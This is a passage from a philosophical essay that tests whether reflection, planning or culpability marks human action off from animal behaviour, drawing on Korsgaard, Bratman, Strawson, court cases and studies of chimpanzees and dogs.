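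Korsgaard agreed that veneer theory is wrong. Protevi's *Study Questions on Frans de Waal, Primates and Philosophers* lists several of her reasons, including that pursuing self-interest takes more cognitive sophistication than we can assume other animals have. A squirrel can want a nut without having any idea of what is good for it overall.

Korsgaard also thought that de Waal was looking for morality in the wrong place. Readers on the BookTalk.org forum quote a passage from her chapter where she allows that an animal may be aware of its purposes and think about how to achieve them. But she says it does not choose to pursue them, because its emotions and its instinctive or learned desires supply its purposes. For her, the essence of morality is the ability to judge what one ought to do and to act on that judgement. She thought that the same ability makes evil possible, and that people suffer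 from judging themselves in ways that suggest psychological damage.

De Waal replied that morality is mainly about limits on behaviour that could help or hurt others. He described it as a tower with moral feelings at the bottom, social pressure in the middle and reasoned judgement at the top, and he placed the break between human beings and other animals partway up the middle level. So he too thought that only people make reasoned moral judgements. *Morality and Rationality* notes that de Waal does not regard reason as a foundation of morality, but accepts that complex reasoning is characteristic of human moral behaviour. Korsgaard and de Waal could agree about everything an ape does when it comforts another ape and still disagree about whether comforting is part of morality. Their agreement that only human beings judge how they ought to act matters more for a criterion of human action.

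One BookTalk.org reader asks why, if Korsgaard accepts that intentions come in degrees across species, morality should not too. But gradual development can still leave a wide gap, and in the chapter Korsgaard says she believes both that other animals are more like people than most suppose and that a deep discontinuity separates them from us. Philip Kitcher, another commentator, suggests how the gap might have opened. He calls creatures "wantons" if they are governed by their strongest impulse at the moment, and he thinks people stopped being wantons once language let them put plans into words and evaluate them together.

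Korsgaard later suggested a different origin for human rationality. A low-ranking animal may hold back from food because of another animal's rank, even without a threat, and she thought this looks like respect for authority. She speculated that people may have become rational when they began to dominate themselves in a similar way.

Mihailov doubts that rank works like this. He describes a 1984 experiment in which Coe and Rosenblum put the dominant male of a group of macaques in a transparent box. While he could see them, the low-ranking males kept away from the females. As soon as the experimenters took him out of the room, they approached the females and mated. When he came back, the low-ranking males bared their teeth in submission, which Coe and Rosenblum took as a sign that the males recognised they had broken a social rule. Mihailov thinks the males may only have been trying to soften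 a punishment. He adds that young rhesus monkeys ignore rank until their third or fourth year and then learn it mainly by being punished. If he is right, Korsgaard's account of how self-government began fails, but the macaques' behaviour is also no longer evidence of self-government in other primates.

### Action without reflection

People do most things without reflecting on their motives. A driver brakes when a ball rolls into the road, and a cook reaches for the salt in the middle of a conversation. The mother in the park might well be halfway across the grass before she thought about whether to run. Thompson, in *Body as unity of action*, says that Korsgaard's main failing is intellectualism, a criticism he takes from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who emphasised the body's own role in action. If human action requires reflection, much of what people do doesn't count as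 human action, but without that requirement it is unclear how the driver's braking differs from the cat's pounce.

Aquinas took the first option for beard-scratching, but it is less attractive for braking, for which we might praise a driver. Korsgaard can take the second, because she defines rationality as a capacity, and a driver need not use it every time she acts. The driver can say afterwards why she braked. She might have braked more gently if she had noticed a lorry close behind her, and we can criticise her if she failed to think when she should have.

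I think this reply works for most everyday action, but it reduces how much the criterion can explain. The driver's unused capacity to reflect does not explain why she braked when she did. It shows what else she could have done and what we can fairly ask of her. It is therefore much better at distinguishing kinds of agent than at distinguishing one act from another. A defender might say that reflection shapes even the driver's habits, since she learned them from an instructor who gave her reasons and she could still change them. That is plausible for driving, but much less so for a mother's lunge towards her child.

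If the capacity to govern oneself by reasons is what separates humans from other animals, all humans must have it and other animals must lack it. Korsgaard holds that infants and people with dementia are rational beings whose reason is undeveloped or no longer working. In *Fellow Creatures* she says that this claim needs a defence but does not give one. Matthew Boyle's view that rationality belongs to a kind of creature might provide it. Whether other animals lack the capacity is partly a matter for experiment, and some researchers think that chimpanzees can revise a belief when the evidence for it fails. Nelson, in *Kantian Animal Moral Psychology*, looks for empirical markers of morality in animals, although most philosophers and scientists think that animals lack the reflection that moral thought requires.

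### From awareness to authority

Korsgaard often describes reflection as stepping back from one's desires. Pendlebury (2025) discusses critics who think this image turns desires into brute impulses unconnected to the person's reason, although many of them doubt that Korsgaard meant it that way. The mother, for example, is afraid because she sees that her son is in danger, and the danger gives her some reason to act even before she approves of her fear.

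A person who can step back from her fear does not necessarily have any control over it. A man who has slept badly may notice that his tiredness is making him rude, and go on being rude. He is aware of the motive as he might be aware of his pulse. Thomas Nagel (1996), in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, praises Korsgaard's analysis but says that awareness alone does not create the problem of what one ought to do. The problem also involves what he calls freedom. We still need to explain why the part of us that reflects should decide anything rather than simply watch.

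Korsgaard answers that once we are conscious of our principles, we cannot help assessing them to some extent, and so must endorse or reject them. This seems true of someone who is making up her mind. The woman in the park cannot just wait to see whether she acts on her anger, because waiting is itself something she could decide to do. She has to treat the decision as hers while she is making it, but her strongest desire, rather than her judgement, may still settle what she does.

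A follower of Hume would say that the woman held back because she wanted to be a decent person more than she wanted to hit the man. Her restraint would then be like that of O'Brien's cat, in that a stronger motive outweighed a weaker one, and Korsgaard's two kinds of self-restraint would differ only in the content of the motive. Korsgaard could reply that this "desire to be decent" is only another name for being moved by the thought that she ought to stop. I don't see how observing the woman could decide between these descriptions. On either description, though, she has a motive that the cat could not have unless it too could think about what it ought to do. The Humean account threatens Korsgaard's claim that this difference lies in the form of the motive, but it doesn't remove the difference.

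## The view that human beings are planning agents

The woman in the park has a few seconds to decide whether to hit the stranger, but much of what people do depends on decisions they made days or years earlier. Michael Bratman (1987), an American philosopher, built a theory of intention around such decisions in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. Davidson had mostly discussed brief actions, like flicking a switch. Bratman began with intentions about the future and treated them as parts of larger plans. A planning agent, in his sense, acts through such intentions.

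Bratman thinks that other animals are not planning agents. According to *Razão primária, intenção e animais não-humanos* ("Primary reason, intention and non-human animals"; Candeira, 2021), Bratman's reason is that they lack the mental resources to understand what they are doing as part of something that extends over time.

### From Monday to Friday

Suppose a woman is wondering whether to visit her sister this weekend or next, and both seem equally good. On Monday she decides to go this Friday, which settles the question, so she can stop thinking about it. Davidson came to identify an intention with an unconditional judgement that an action is desirable. But the woman judges both weekends equally desirable and intends to travel on only one of them, so her intention must be more than that judgement. It is also more than a desire, since she had wanted to see her sister for months without doing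 anything about it. According to Bratman, a desire is only one influence on what an agent does, whereas an intention controls it unless the agent reconsiders.

Once she has decided to go, she has to work out how to get there and who will feed the cat. Her plan is partial, so she can settle these questions as the week goes on. In the meantime, it rules some things out. When a colleague invites her to dinner on Friday, she declines without comparing the dinner with the visit. She also ignores a cheap coach that leaves at noon, because she intends to be in a meeting until two. Bratman's summary of his later essays, *Précis of Michael E. Bratman, Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, calls this a "filter of admissibility".

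He holds that several norms apply to plans:

- **Consistency.** The woman must be able to carry out all her plans together in the world as she believes it to be. She breaks this norm if she intends to catch the five o'clock train while believing that the railway has cancelled it. A related norm, which Bratman calls agglomerativity, is that someone who intends to do A and intends to do B should be able to intend to do both. She cannot do this if A is arriving in Edinburgh at six and B is hearing a concert in Leeds at the same hour.
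- **Means-end coherence.** She must fill in her plan by the time she thinks she needs to. She can do without a ticket on Monday. If she believes on Thursday night that the last seats are about to sell out, she can't coherently go on intending to take the train without intending to buy a ticket.
- **Stability.** She should not keep reopening the question without a good reason. A forecast of drizzle is not a good reason, but her sister catching flu would be.

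Bratman (2016) points out that consistency and coherence apply to a person's plans at any one time, while stability concerns what she does with them over time.

People need plans partly because they have limited time and attention. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes a design for a rational agent with these limits. A creature that could think instantly and without effort might work out the best thing to do afresh at every moment. The woman can't do this, and there would be little point in buying a ticket if she expected to change her mind by Friday. But animals have limited time and attention too, so these limits cannot by themselves explain why only human beings would plan. Bratman would have to add that people pursue projects long and complicated enough to need plans, and that they are able to make them.

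If the woman were a purposive agent who always acted on her strongest present desire, she might also reach Edinburgh. On Monday she wants above all to see her sister, so she buys a ticket. On Tuesday her colleague describes the dinner, and she accepts because she now wants to go to that more. On Friday she does whichever of the two she then wants more. She may choose intelligently, even taking into account the money she would waste on the ticket. But the fact that she decided on Monday to go does not itself affect her choice on Friday, so her sister would be unwise to rely on her coming.

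### Foresight, self-control and commitment

Bratman's criterion concerns planning as commitment, which is settling on a course of action and letting that decision limit what one considers afterwards. Researchers who ask whether animals plan often mean something else by "planning". They may mean foresight, which is representing a future situation or need and preparing for it now, or self-control, which is resisting something attractive now for the sake of something later.

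Most research on animal planning concerns foresight. Byrne, Sanz and Morgan (2013), in *Chimpanzees plan their tool use*, define planning as a kind of problem solving in which an animal works out a suitable course of action from what it remembers and can see. An animal could work out a course of action in this way without settling on it. *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking* (2015) notes that studies have often concentrated on whether animals anticipate future needs. Experiments on apes that save tools and jays that store food are examples.

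Foresight doesn't require commitment. A man of thirty may see clearly that he will be poor at seventy, and feel uneasy about it every payday, without ever deciding to save. Commitment without any foresight is harder, since a person who intends to do something on Friday must have some idea of doing it then.

A failure of self-control can look like a failure of foresight. Tecwyn and colleagues (2013) gave two species of ape a task in which they had to rotate paddles to bring a reward within reach. The apes did badly in the first experiment. In the second, they could turn the paddle holding the reward first and still succeed, and most managed suitable sequences of up to three turns. They may have done badly in the first experiment because they couldn't resist acting on the reward at once, even if they could work out the steps.

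Self-control and commitment are easier to confuse, because people often use one to support the other. The philosopher Richard Holton describes resolutions, which are intentions to stick to another intention despite expected temptation. On Sunday a man might resolve not to drink at Thursday's party, knowing that by then one glass will seem harmless. If he drinks anyway, he had a plan but lacked the self-control to keep it. The woman's trip to Edinburgh may need no self-control if nothing tempts her to stay at home.

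### Kaufmann's case for chimpanzees

Kaufmann (2015) argues in *Animal Mental Action* that chimpanzees can plan. On the usual view, a person can move her hand towards a cup without having any concepts, but needs them to intend something further ahead. To decide in the morning to cook dinner that evening, she would need concepts of food and cooking. If concepts require language, chimpanzees cannot have such intentions. Kaufmann replies that an intention about the future can have nonconceptual content, which means that a creature can have the intention without the concepts we would use to describe it. A chimpanzee might then intend to drive a monkey towards another chimpanzee without having a concept of driving.

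This argument shows at most that chimpanzees could plan. For evidence that they do, Kaufmann (2026), in *Evolutionarily primitive social entities*, cites Christophe Boesch and Hedwige Boesch-Achermann's observations of chimpanzees in the Taï Forest of Ivory Coast. Up to four of them hunt together, usually for red colobus monkeys. A driver forces the monkey in a particular direction through the treetops, and a blocker keeps it from turning aside. A chaser climbs after it from below, while an ambusher cuts off its escape. Chimpanzees that worked harder or took greater risks get more of the meat. They start learning to hunt at about eight to ten years old and need about twenty years of practice to master it.

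Boesch and Boesch-Achermann think four things keep this cooperation stable. The chimpanzees recognise one another, remember for a time what others did, value those actions, and enforce those values socially. Kaufmann matches these to capacities in Bratman's theory, linking memory to action that extends over time and valuing to the ability to govern oneself.

Remembering what another chimpanzee did is not very close to having an intention in Bratman's sense, because the memory concerns the past and the intention concerns the future. A chimpanzee could remember that another had driven the monkey during a hunt, and let that chimpanzee take a larger share of the meat, even if neither had decided anything beforehand.

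The roles are better evidence, because a chimpanzee that keeps to its role may be carrying out a plan. Kaufmann says that a hunt can succeed as long as each chimpanzee keeps to its role. But each one's role depends on its position relative to the monkey. The psychologists Henrike Moll and Michael Tomasello think the chimpanzees have no shared goal or roles, and that each adjusts its behaviour to what the others are doing. On this view, a chimpanzee that sees the monkey fleeing to the left goes left because it has the best chance of catching the monkey there, and an observer calls that chimpanzee the blocker.

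Kaufmann answers that such a stable division of labour is hard to explain as individuals acting for themselves, and cites a 2021 study by Raphaela Heesen and colleagues as evidence that chimpanzees make joint commitments. These commitments to a partner during a shared activity may show that a chimpanzee cares about its partner without showing that it has a plan for later. *Joint action without and beyond planning*, a thesis on how people act together, takes a position between these two, arguing that people can coordinate successfully without plan-like intentions and that what they do is still more than a set of separate individual actions. If people can do this, chimpanzees may be able to as well, and their hunting could be cooperative without being planned in Bratman's sense.

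Kaufmann also observes that a football team still exists between matches, whereas a chimpanzee hunting team exists only during the hunt. This matters because, on Bratman's account, intentions have much of their effect between the decision and the action. On Tuesday the woman is doing nothing about Edinburgh, but her intention still leads her to turn down the dinner. None of these descriptions of the hunts shows a chimpanzee turning something down in the morning because it is going to hunt in the afternoon.

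Chimpanzees may come closer to this kind of planning when they look for breakfast. *Chimps plan for a good early breakfast* (2014) reports that wild chimpanzees sleep on the way to their breakfast sites, and will travel in the dark, when predators are active, to reach figs and other scarce fruit. They choose where to sleep a whole night before the meal, which is good evidence of foresight, although some philosophers and psychologists would ask whether they represent the next morning at all.

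Kaufmann and Viera (2026), in *Temporal Cognition in Apes*, illustrate this doubt with a leaking tap that fills a bucket about once a day and a basil plant that needs water every 24 hours. Someone can follow the rule "when the bucket is full, water the plant" without thinking about time, or can use the bucket as a clock and follow the rule "when 24 hours have passed, water the plant". The plant gets watered either way. Hamsters trained to find food in one arm of a maze in the morning and another in the evening might similarly be responding to a bodily rhythm without representing the time of day. Kaufmann and Viera argue that Taï chimpanzees do represent time. If they are right, the case for foresight is stronger, but this would not show that chimpanzees decide in advance what to do, since a person can know when a flight leaves and how long it takes to reach the airport without having decided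 to catch it.

The chimpanzee may choose its nest with the figs in mind and then, at dawn, go to whatever it wants most. To find evidence of commitment, researchers would need to see a chimpanzee keep to its original route when an equally good source of food turned up in another direction, even though it would have taken the new food if it had not already chosen. They would also have to rule out habit, since an animal may follow a familiar path without having decided on anything. The hunting and foraging observations are therefore evidence of cooperation and foresight, but they do not establish whether chimpanzees commit themselves to plans.

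What counts as commitment also depends on how one understands Bratman's norms. If an agent only has to behave as the norms require, for instance by ignoring options that conflict with what it has already chosen, an animal might well qualify. But Bratman says these norms *guide* a planning agent's thinking. Stanford News' *Humans make plans to gain autonomy over their lives, Stanford scholar says* describes how people whose plans go wrong call what they did a mistake, blame themselves and apologise to those affected. A chimpanzee that leaves a hunt halfway through might do none of this. If planning requires a sense that one ought to stick to a plan, Bratman's criterion comes close to Korsgaard's normative self-government and will be just as hard to test in animals.

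### Spontaneous acts

People do many things intentionally without having planned them. Someone catches a cup as it slides off a table, or hugs a friend she has run into at the station. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, holds that almost all our intentional activity is part of a longer activity we have planned. This is often true. The woman who hugs her friend is at the station because she is going to Edinburgh, and she keeps the hug short because her train is about to leave.

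However, her plan hardly explains the hug, though it does explain why she is at the station and why she soon lets go. "Almost all" also leaves room for exceptions. Someone with nothing planned on a Sunday afternoon may get up and dance because a song comes on the radio. A defender can appeal instead to the capacity to plan, as Korsgaard appeals to the capacity to reflect, but then planning, like reflection, would distinguish human agents from other animals better than it distinguishes human acts from animal behaviour.

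### Whether plans are special

A different objection is that people don't treat their decisions as settled in the way Bratman claims. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) challenges his claims that forming an intention comes before planning, ends deliberation, and moves the agent from thinking about ends to thinking about means. The objection draws on reinforcement learning, a theory in which agents make choices, observe the results and learn from any difference between what happened and what they expected. If people work this way, the woman may find the fares so high that she begins to wonder whether the visit is worth it, and so returns from means to ends. Bratman can allow this, because she can have a stable intention and still reconsider it when she has a good reason. It would be a serious problem for his account only if people reconsidered all the time.

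The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum doubts that the norms of planning apply only to plans. He argues that someone carrying out a plan with several steps is subject to the same rational requirements as someone in the middle of an action. A person making an omelette, for example, checks the fridge, buys milk, breaks the eggs and melts the butter. If he is right, we can explain why the woman should buy her ticket without mentioning a special state of intending to travel.

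This would make it harder to use planning to separate people from other animals. A chimpanzee that has picked up a stick and is walking towards a termite mound is also in the middle of something, and must do one thing to do the next. The woman's journey might differ from the chimpanzee's mainly in being longer and having more gaps. A defender of Bratman could answer that the gaps matter, because keeping a project going for four days while doing other things takes a special ability. Tenenbaum can accept that people have this ability, and defenders of the criterion would still have to show that no animal has it.

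### One kind of human agency

Even if only human beings can plan, planning may characterize one kind of human agency rather than human action in general. Bratman's *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) says that we are purposive agents, and that "adult humans in a broadly modern world" are more than that. He argues that a reasonably complete theory of human action must mention planning, but this leaves room for human agents who don't plan. A two-year-old who carries her shoes to the door because she wants to go out is acting intentionally, but she may have no settled plans. Some people with severe amnesia may not have any either.

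Candeira objects that Bratman's line between purposive agents and planning agents is stipulative, and that Bratman draws it by making the human mind too intellectual. Bratman can reply that a distinction is worth drawing if it explains enough, wherever the line falls between species. His theory explains a good deal, including how people can build a house together or take out a loan. They can do these things because they settle in advance what they will do, and others can rely on them to do it.

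It is less clear whether planning explains this on its own. A creature can't decide on Monday to travel on Friday unless it can think about Friday, which on Searle's view requires language. The woman also uses language to tell her sister when to expect her. Perhaps a capacity for commitment came first, and language extended it from the next few minutes to the next few years. If so, language would account for much of the difference between her plans and anything a chimpanzee could settle on.

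## The view that culpability marks human action

If the woman who promised to visit her sister on Friday stays at home, her sister can ask why. The woman might offer an excuse, such as a cancelled train, or a justification, such as a colleague who collapsed and needed her help. If she has neither, she owes her sister an apology. We don't expect any of this from a cat that stays out all weekend. Steward points out that animals are not answerable to anyone for their mistakes, and that we don't demand justifications or excuses from them because we can't. We can train a dog to behave differently, but arguably we can't get it to see that the new way is better.

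To be culpable is to be rightly open to blame for something one did or failed to do. Culpability is attractive as a criterion partly because people who disagree about the other criteria often agree about this one. A zookeeper may think that her chimpanzees have beliefs and make plans, but not that the one that bit her colleague did anything wrong. Aquinas held that only the human kind of voluntary act is open to praise or blame, and Korsgaard that nobody would blame an animal for being unprincipled. Culpability also seems closely tied to action, since people mostly blame each other for things they do.

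### What blame presupposes

Suppose a man comes home to find his grandmother's vase in pieces and his flatmate standing over it. Before he blames the flatmate, he should find out whether the flatmate had any control over what happened, since somebody may have pushed him into the shelf. He should also ask whether the flatmate knew, or could have known, what he was doing. Someone who drops a sealed box may have had no way of knowing it held a vase. To be blameworthy, the flatmate must also understand the norm he broke, that people should take care of each other's things. A toddler might smash the vase on purpose without understanding that it was wrong.

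Philosophers argue most about control. Some think that if earlier causes determined everything the flatmate did, he lacked the control that blame requires, and so did everyone else. The British philosopher Peter Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, tried to avoid this dispute by looking at when people stop blaming each other. He began with resentment, gratitude and hurt feelings, which he called reactive attitudes because they are reactions to the good or ill will that others show us. If a man treads on a friend's hand while trying to help her, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but she will not resent it in the same way.

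Strawson then divided the considerations that soften or remove resentment into two kinds. Some, which philosophers now call excuses, concern the injury. If the friend learns that the man didn't realise her hand was there, or that somebody pushed him, she will see that he meant her no harm but still expect him to treat her with consideration. Others, called exemptions, concern the person who caused the injury, who may be a small child, live in a world of delusion or have no moral sense. Exemptions lead her to stop making the ordinary demands on that person, sometimes permanently.

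When she exempts him, she adopts what Strawson called the objective attitude. She sees him as someone to manage, treat, train or avoid. She may fear, pity or even love him, but she cannot resent him. As Strawson put it, "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him". He was writing about attitudes to other people, but this also describes how a sensible walker treats a bull in a field. It also explains why we don't usually look for excuses on an animal's behalf. A man whose dog has eaten the Sunday roast does not wonder whether it had a good reason, because he doesn't think the dog had an obligation to leave the roast alone.

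The owner may still shout at his dog and mean it. Strawson mainly describes when people feel resentment, but a criterion for human action has to specify when they are right to feel it. He thought that nobody could justify the whole practice from outside, or needed to, because it is part of human life. But a woman who still resents a man after learning that somebody pushed him is mistaken by the practice's own standards. The owner may be mistaken too, if his dog lacks whatever would entitle us to demand goodwill from it.

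### Fault without intention, and intention without fault

Criminal law treats culpability and intention separately, which is inconvenient for defenders of the criterion. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state legislatures, distinguishes four grades of fault. Suppose a driver kills a cyclist. She does it purposely if she swerves in order to hit him. She does it knowingly if she only wants to escape from the police but is practically certain that she will hit him on the way. She is reckless if she overtakes on a blind bend, ignoring a serious risk she knows she poses to anyone coming the other way. She is negligent if she is looking for a song on the car radio and fails to notice the cyclist when any reasonably careful driver would have.

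The negligent driver is culpable, although less so than the others. Yet if someone asked her why she ran the cyclist over, she could truthfully say she was not aware that she was doing it, and for Anscombe that answer shows the act was not intentional. One might trace her fault back to something she did intentionally, such as reaching for the radio, but this works less well for a nurse who forgets to give a patient his evening tablets. The nurse never decided to forget, and her fault lies in something she didn't do. People can therefore be culpable without acting intentionally, and even without acting at all.

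A person can also plan a killing without being culpable for it. In January 1843 Daniel M'Naghten, a Scottish woodturner, shot Edward Drummond in the back in London, apparently taking him for the prime minister, Robert Peel. M'Naghten believed that the governing Tories were persecuting him and meant to kill him, and he had been loitering near the government offices for days. Drummond died, and the jury found M'Naghten not guilty by reason of insanity. The judges who later explained the law to the House of Lords said that this defence applies only if the defendant did not know what he was doing or did not know that it was wrong.

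M'Naghten shot a man on purpose, for a reason he could have stated, after what looks like some planning. By the standards of intention, language and planning, this was clearly a human action, but he was not to blame for it. So people are not culpable for every human action, or even for every intentional killing. A defender of the culpability view might say that M'Naghten could still be blamed for other things, if his delusion left the rest of his judgement intact. Strawson allowed for this by saying that we exempt people to the *extent* that we see them as deluded. But for someone with a more general disorder, the defender would have to say that culpability belongs to human beings as a kind, even if that individual is not culpable.

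### The sow of Falaise

Courts have sometimes put animals on trial. In 1386 a sow killed an infant at Falaise, in Normandy, by tearing at its face and arms. A court there sentenced her to have her own head and forelegs mutilated and then to be hanged. The hangman received ten sous, ten deniers and a new pair of gloves. According to the American scholar E. P. Evans, whose 1906 history of animal trials made the case well known, the executioners dressed the sow in a man's clothes.

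Perhaps the court thought the sow was to blame. A 1457 trial at Savigny, in Burgundy, gives this interpretation some support. A sow there had killed a five-year-old boy, and the court condemned her but not her six piglets. They had blood on them, but nobody could prove that they had taken part. The Savigny court may have wanted to punish only the guilty, but its concern for proof doesn't establish this, because we would also want proof of which dog had bitten a postman before destroying it, without having to think it guilty.

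The mutilation of the sow at Falaise copied the child's injuries, which suggests retaliation, and that may have required only that the sow had done the harm. Until 1846, English law could make the owner of a cart that had killed someone forfeit the cart or pay its value, though nobody thought the cart was at fault. Punishing an animal therefore does not show that people thought it culpable, and if they did, they may have been wrong. Philippe de Beaumanoir, a French judge writing about a century before the Falaise trial, criticised lords who put animals to death for killing people. He called it a waste of justice, because an animal does not know good from evil and cannot understand that it is suffering for what it did. His objection concerns an animal's ability to understand norms and leaves open whether it can control its actions.

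Courts now generally treat animals as property. Bryant (2024), in *What If Animals Are Moral Agents?*, notes that neither courts nor legislatures yet consider animals capable of being legal persons. The question came up in the case of Happy, an elephant living alone at the Bronx Zoo. The authorities may still destroy a dog that has killed a child, but they do it to protect other people, and if they blame anyone, they blame the owner.

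### Whether openness to blame explains anything

Most of what people do, such as buttering toast or taking the stairs, deserves neither praise nor blame. These are still human actions, so the criterion must be that the agent is open to blame, not that she deserves it. A woman buttering her toast meets this criterion because she has the control and understanding that blame presupposes. She would be culpable if the butter were her flatmate's and she had promised to leave it alone.

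But then the explanation seems to lie in those capacities. Similarly, only people who can see, steer and read road signs are fit to hold a driving licence, but we explain how they drive by their eyesight and training, not by their fitness for a licence. The woman's memory of her promise and her belief that she should keep it help explain why she left the butter alone, and the fact that she would have been to blame for breaking it adds little.

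A defender could reply that blame helps to produce these capacities. The philosopher Manuel Vargas holds that praise and blame lead people to adopt norms and follow them for the norms' own sake. Stoecker similarly argued that children learn to think by having to justify themselves. Adults, too, behave differently because they expect to answer for what they do. *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations* (2012) describes a test of something close to this in fourteen chimpanzees. Each could pull a rope to move another chimpanzee's food out of reach or, in a separate task, to bring food within the other's reach. Sometimes a high-ranking male was watching. As the title indicates, the chimpanzees did not try to manage their reputations, whereas five-year-old children did.

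If Vargas is right, the practice of blaming has shaped human action a good deal, but it can only have this effect on a creature that can take blame as criticism. A puppy and a child may both stop chewing a shoe when someone shouts at them. The child can also come to understand why she shouldn't chew it, and will then leave other people's hats alone as well. The practice of blame could have contributed to this understanding, but the understanding explains why she leaves a hat alone.

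### Moral subjects and moral agents

The British philosopher Mark Rowlands distinguishes moral subjects from moral agents, which discussions of moral agency tend to conflate. A moral subject is moved by moral reasons, and a moral agent is also responsible for how it acts on them. In *Can Animals Be Moral?* he argues that some animals are moral subjects. One of his examples is an elephant that tries to lift a dying companion back onto her feet. If the companion's distress moves the elephant to help, she is acting on the kind of reason we would admire in a person, even if she never asks herself whether she ought to.

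Rowlands also doubts that asking herself this question would give the elephant control over her motives. If she had to examine her wish to help in order to control it, she would seem to need control over the examining too, and so on. He therefore distinguishes moral agents from moral subjects by "a kind of level of understanding". Steward connects this with the ability to intervene in one's own habits after reflecting on them or learning something new. For example, a man who always gives his son the window seat may notice that his daughter minds and start to let them take turns.

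Steward largely accepts this distinction. She thinks a cow wandering across a field may well settle where it goes, so she doubts the traditional reason for not blaming animals, which was that they do not really act or have no freedom to do otherwise. She also grants that some animal societies have norms that their members enforce, and that many decent people seldom examine their motives. Even so, she finds it implausible that animals are morally responsible. She thinks they lack understanding rather than agency, which is roughly what Beaumanoir said of the animals in the medieval courts. If she is right, culpability follows from a difference in understanding, and any deep difference between human action and animal action must lie in that understanding.

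In *The Moral Agency of Animals*, Ring objects that Rowlands's moral subjects only respond to moral reasons, whereas acting *for* such a reason requires keeping track of it. But she also thinks he sets the standard for responsibility too high, because he confuses moral agency with moral autonomy, an ideal that some human beings can aim at. This second criticism has some force, because if a man who has never questioned the morals he grew up with can still be to blame for cheating his neighbour, responsibility cannot require much independence of mind.

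In *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?*, Simoneau-Gilbert (2025) observes that philosophers have tied moral agency to knowledge and self-control, and argues against the view that a creature must reach some threshold to count. People vary a lot in both capacities, and we blame a tired nurse less than a rested one. But someone who thinks that only people are culpable could accept that moral agency comes in degrees and still say that all other animals have none.

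### Rules of play

Starting from Strawson, Behdadi argues in *A Practice-Focused Case for Animal Moral Agency* that anything that takes part in a practice of holding others responsible and being held responsible is a moral agent. Dogs, wolves and coyotes do this when they play, so Behdadi counts them as moral agents. Most philosophers instead ask whether an animal has certain mental capacities, such as reflection.

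A dog that wants to play crouches on its forelegs with its hindquarters in the air, which ethologists call a play bow. It usually bows only when the other dog is facing it; otherwise it barks or paws to get its attention. Stronger dogs bite less hard than they could, and may roll onto their backs. If one dog bites too hard, the other often stops and cocks its head, and the first may bow again before they carry on. Dogs tend to avoid or chase off those that repeatedly break the rules, but they are lenient with the young. Behdadi compares the cocked head to a demand for an explanation, the second bow to an excuse or apology, and the leniency to Strawson's exemptions.

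People often ask for and give excuses without words. If someone shoves a woman in a cafeteria queue, she may say "ouch" and glare at him, and he may lift his open hands to show that it was an accident. Behdadi thinks that dogs do much the same, which is a direct reply to the claim that nobody can ask an animal for an excuse.

Behdadi argues that dogs come to follow the rules of play for their own sake. A sceptic could say that dogs play gently because rough players lose their playmates, but Behdadi replies that this doesn't explain why large dogs keep to the rules with small ones, who could hardly punish them. Habit might explain it, though. A puppy that learned to bite softly because hard bites ended the game may go on doing so without a reward, just as a trained dog sits at the kerb without one. The dog might still have no idea that it ought to be gentle.

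The man in the queue lifts his hands because he sees that the woman thinks he has wronged her. A dog that bows after a hard bite may do so for the same kind of reason, or only because bowing tends to restart the game. Behdadi's own account requires participants to recognise norms and respond intelligibly when others react to a breach, and it is hard to tell from watching dogs play whether they have these capacities. Even if dogs do hold each other to the rules of play, Behdadi leaves open how far this would make them answerable to us.

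### The guilty look

Strawson described three related attitudes: resentment of what others do to us, indignation at what others do to third parties, and guilt about what we do ourselves. Researchers have looked for something like each of these in animals, and guilt in dogs has attracted the most popular interest. Many owners say their dog looks guilty after doing something wrong, lowering its ears and averting its eyes.

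The psychologist Alexandra Horowitz tested this in 2009 with fourteen pet dogs. Each owner told the dog not to eat a treat and then left the room. Horowitz later told the owner whether the dog had eaten it, but not always truthfully. Scientific American's *Do Dogs Feel Guilty?* reports that the dogs were more likely to look guilty after a scolding, whether or not they had done anything wrong, and that scolding had a stronger effect on the dogs that had obeyed.

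In *Are owners' reports of their dogs’ ‘guilty look’ influenced by the dogs’ action…?*, Ostojić, Tkalčić and Clayton (2015) tested whether dogs might look guilty without a scolding because they remembered eating food or saw that it was gone. They varied both factors and asked returning owners whether their dog looked guilty. Neither affected the owners' answers. The look is probably a way of appeasing an angry person, which a dog could pick up through associative learning, by finding out which responses end a scolding. Dogs may feel some guilt that they show in another way or not at all, but the guilty look is not good evidence of it. The same doubt applies to the lowered ears and crouching that Behdadi suggests may express remorse after a play fight gets out of hand.

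### Unwilling and unable

There is better evidence that animals respond to what someone meant to do, which people must first be able to recognise if they are to resent the right people. In *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'* (2004), Call, Hare and colleagues had an experimenter pass food to chimpanzees through a panel, but in some trials he did not hand it over. Sometimes he was unwilling, and stared at the food, ate it himself or teased the chimpanzee with it. At other times he was unable, for instance because he clumsily dropped it. According to *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, the researchers paired each unwilling action with two unable ones in which the food and the experimenter's gaze moved in much the same way. The chimpanzees produced more behaviours and left the testing station sooner when the experimenter was unwilling.

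Other species make a similar distinction. In *‘Unwilling’ versus ‘unable’*, Canteloup and Meunier (2017) found it in Tonkean macaques by testing them with a woman who would not hand over food, one who could not because of a barrier, and one who was busy with a pebble. *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action* (2021) reports that dogs waited longer to fetch a treat that a person had deliberately withheld than one she had accidentally failed to hand over.

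None of this shows that the animals resented the person who teased them. A chimpanzee may leave early only because it has learned that people who tease do not hand over the food. A person can make the same prediction about a broken vending machine. Treating someone well or badly in return for what he meant to do would come closer to gratitude or resentment.

Benozio, House and Tomasello (2023) found some evidence of this. Great apes do not normally swap food with each other. But when ten chimpanzees and two bonobos had reason to think that another ape had given them food intentionally, they gave food back about 75 to 80 per cent of the time, as often as four-year-old children did. They were less inclined than the children to refuse food to a partner who had refused them. The sample was small, and the apes may have given food back in order to get more. Even so, they were apparently responding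 to the intention behind the food as well as to the food itself.

### Cucumbers and grapes

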